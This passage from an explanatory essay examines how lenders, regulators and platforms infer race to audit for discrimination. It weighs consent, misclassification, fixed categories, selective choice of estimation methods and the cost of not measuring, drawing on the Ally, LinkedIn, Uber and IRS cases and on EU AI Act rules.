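The disagreement is partly about the wording of the laws. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because the act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Republican staff argued that year that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase about consequences. The Supreme Court had not yet decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact. The lawsuit filed in October 2026 challenges the CFPB's change.

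It is still illegal for lenders to treat applicants differently because of race. A measured gap is weaker evidence of this, because it shows a difference in outcomes but not the reason for it. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with their own strict laws against discrimination. A national lender therefore still has reasons to measure its gaps, even if the CFPB no longer asks about them.

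The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

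### Consent and reuse

A person who leaves a question about race blank may have done so on purpose, and predicting the answer overrides that choice. Ally's borrowers had no say in this. LinkedIn's members can opt out, but that is weaker than asking for consent because many people never look at their privacy settings.

The usual reply is that auditors use the predictions only in aggregate, so no prediction affects how anyone is treated. This is a good answer for a study that publishes one gap and deletes the individual predictions, but it does not cover payments to individuals, as in the Ally case, where a wrong prediction could cost someone money.

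Promises to use the data only in aggregate also depend on who could break them. LinkedIn's encryption makes it hard for either team alone to link a member's race to an outcome, but both teams work for the same company and could in principle pool their keys. Encryption also cannot prevent someone with access to names and ZIP codes from running BISG again, because the census tables are public. It protects the survey answers well, because nobody can reconstruct them from public tables.

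Voluntary surveys avoid the problem of consent, but as LinkedIn found, few people answer and those who do are unrepresentative. Combining a survey with predictions makes better use of the answers but raises the same problem for everyone who did not answer.

Another reply is to use a deliberately weak proxy for race. Zhu and colleagues argue that a weak proxy reveals less about each person, and that the auditor can correct the estimated gap afterwards. But the correction requires the proxy's error rates, and if these come from people whose race is known, the auditor still needs some people's consent.

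### Wrong labels and fixed categories

Some people object to being misclassified even if it has no practical consequences. LinkedIn's designers rejected an earlier version of their system for this reason. It would have stored the randomised survey answers, so some members who had truthfully reported their race would have had a false one on file. In the final version, the probabilities for each member's race exist only while a measurement is running.

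Probabilities are less offensive than labels because they express uncertainty about a person instead of asserting something that may be false. They do not help people who belong to none of the six categories or to several. Badrinarayanan and colleagues defend these categories as the most widely used in government and research, which makes results comparable but does not answer the objection. An auditor who wants to know how one Asian nationality fares needs data that record it, and can usually get them only by asking people.

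### Choosing the convenient method

A company that audits itself can try several methods and report the smallest gap. For the lender that favours group a among neighbours, the true gap is 36 points, but the estimates range from 19.2 to 120 points. Published research supports each method, so a company could defend the lowest figure without saying anything false.

On real data, the result can also depend on the method chosen. Appel and colleagues describe a study of Uber riders that used five methods to estimate several differences between racial groups. The estimates varied in size. For every outcome, at least four of the five had the same direction, but a company that had used only the remaining method could have missed a difference that the others found. A method based on where riders travelled was better at detecting unequal exposure to pollution, while methods based on names are better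 suited to cases where people react to the name itself.

Appel and colleagues recommend using several methods and asking why their results differ. This makes selective reporting harder only if the company publishes all the results or commits to a method before seeing any. The Ally order set the method in advance by requiring the agencies' methods for later tests. The CFPB deliberately did not require other lenders to use any particular method.

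Regulators can also choose the estimator that suits them. The CFPB had two defensible estimators, knew that they probably erred in opposite directions, and used the one that gave the larger gap. Publishing both figures, with the assumption behind each, would have answered much of the criticism about overstatement. It would also have shown Ally's borrowers how uncertain the $300 estimate was.

### The cost of not measuring

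Refusing to infer race also has a drawback, because a gap that nobody measures can persist unnoticed. Without predictions, neither the IRS nor the public would have learned how much more often the agency audited Black taxpayers, and the IRS might not have changed its selection rules.

That argument is strongest where the estimate is good enough to guide a decision. The tax researchers could check their assumptions against labelled data, but the CFPB had no comparable check for Ally's car loans. A small random survey of borrowers, with their consent, could have provided one, although the ban on asking applicants about race would have limited what Ally itself could collect.
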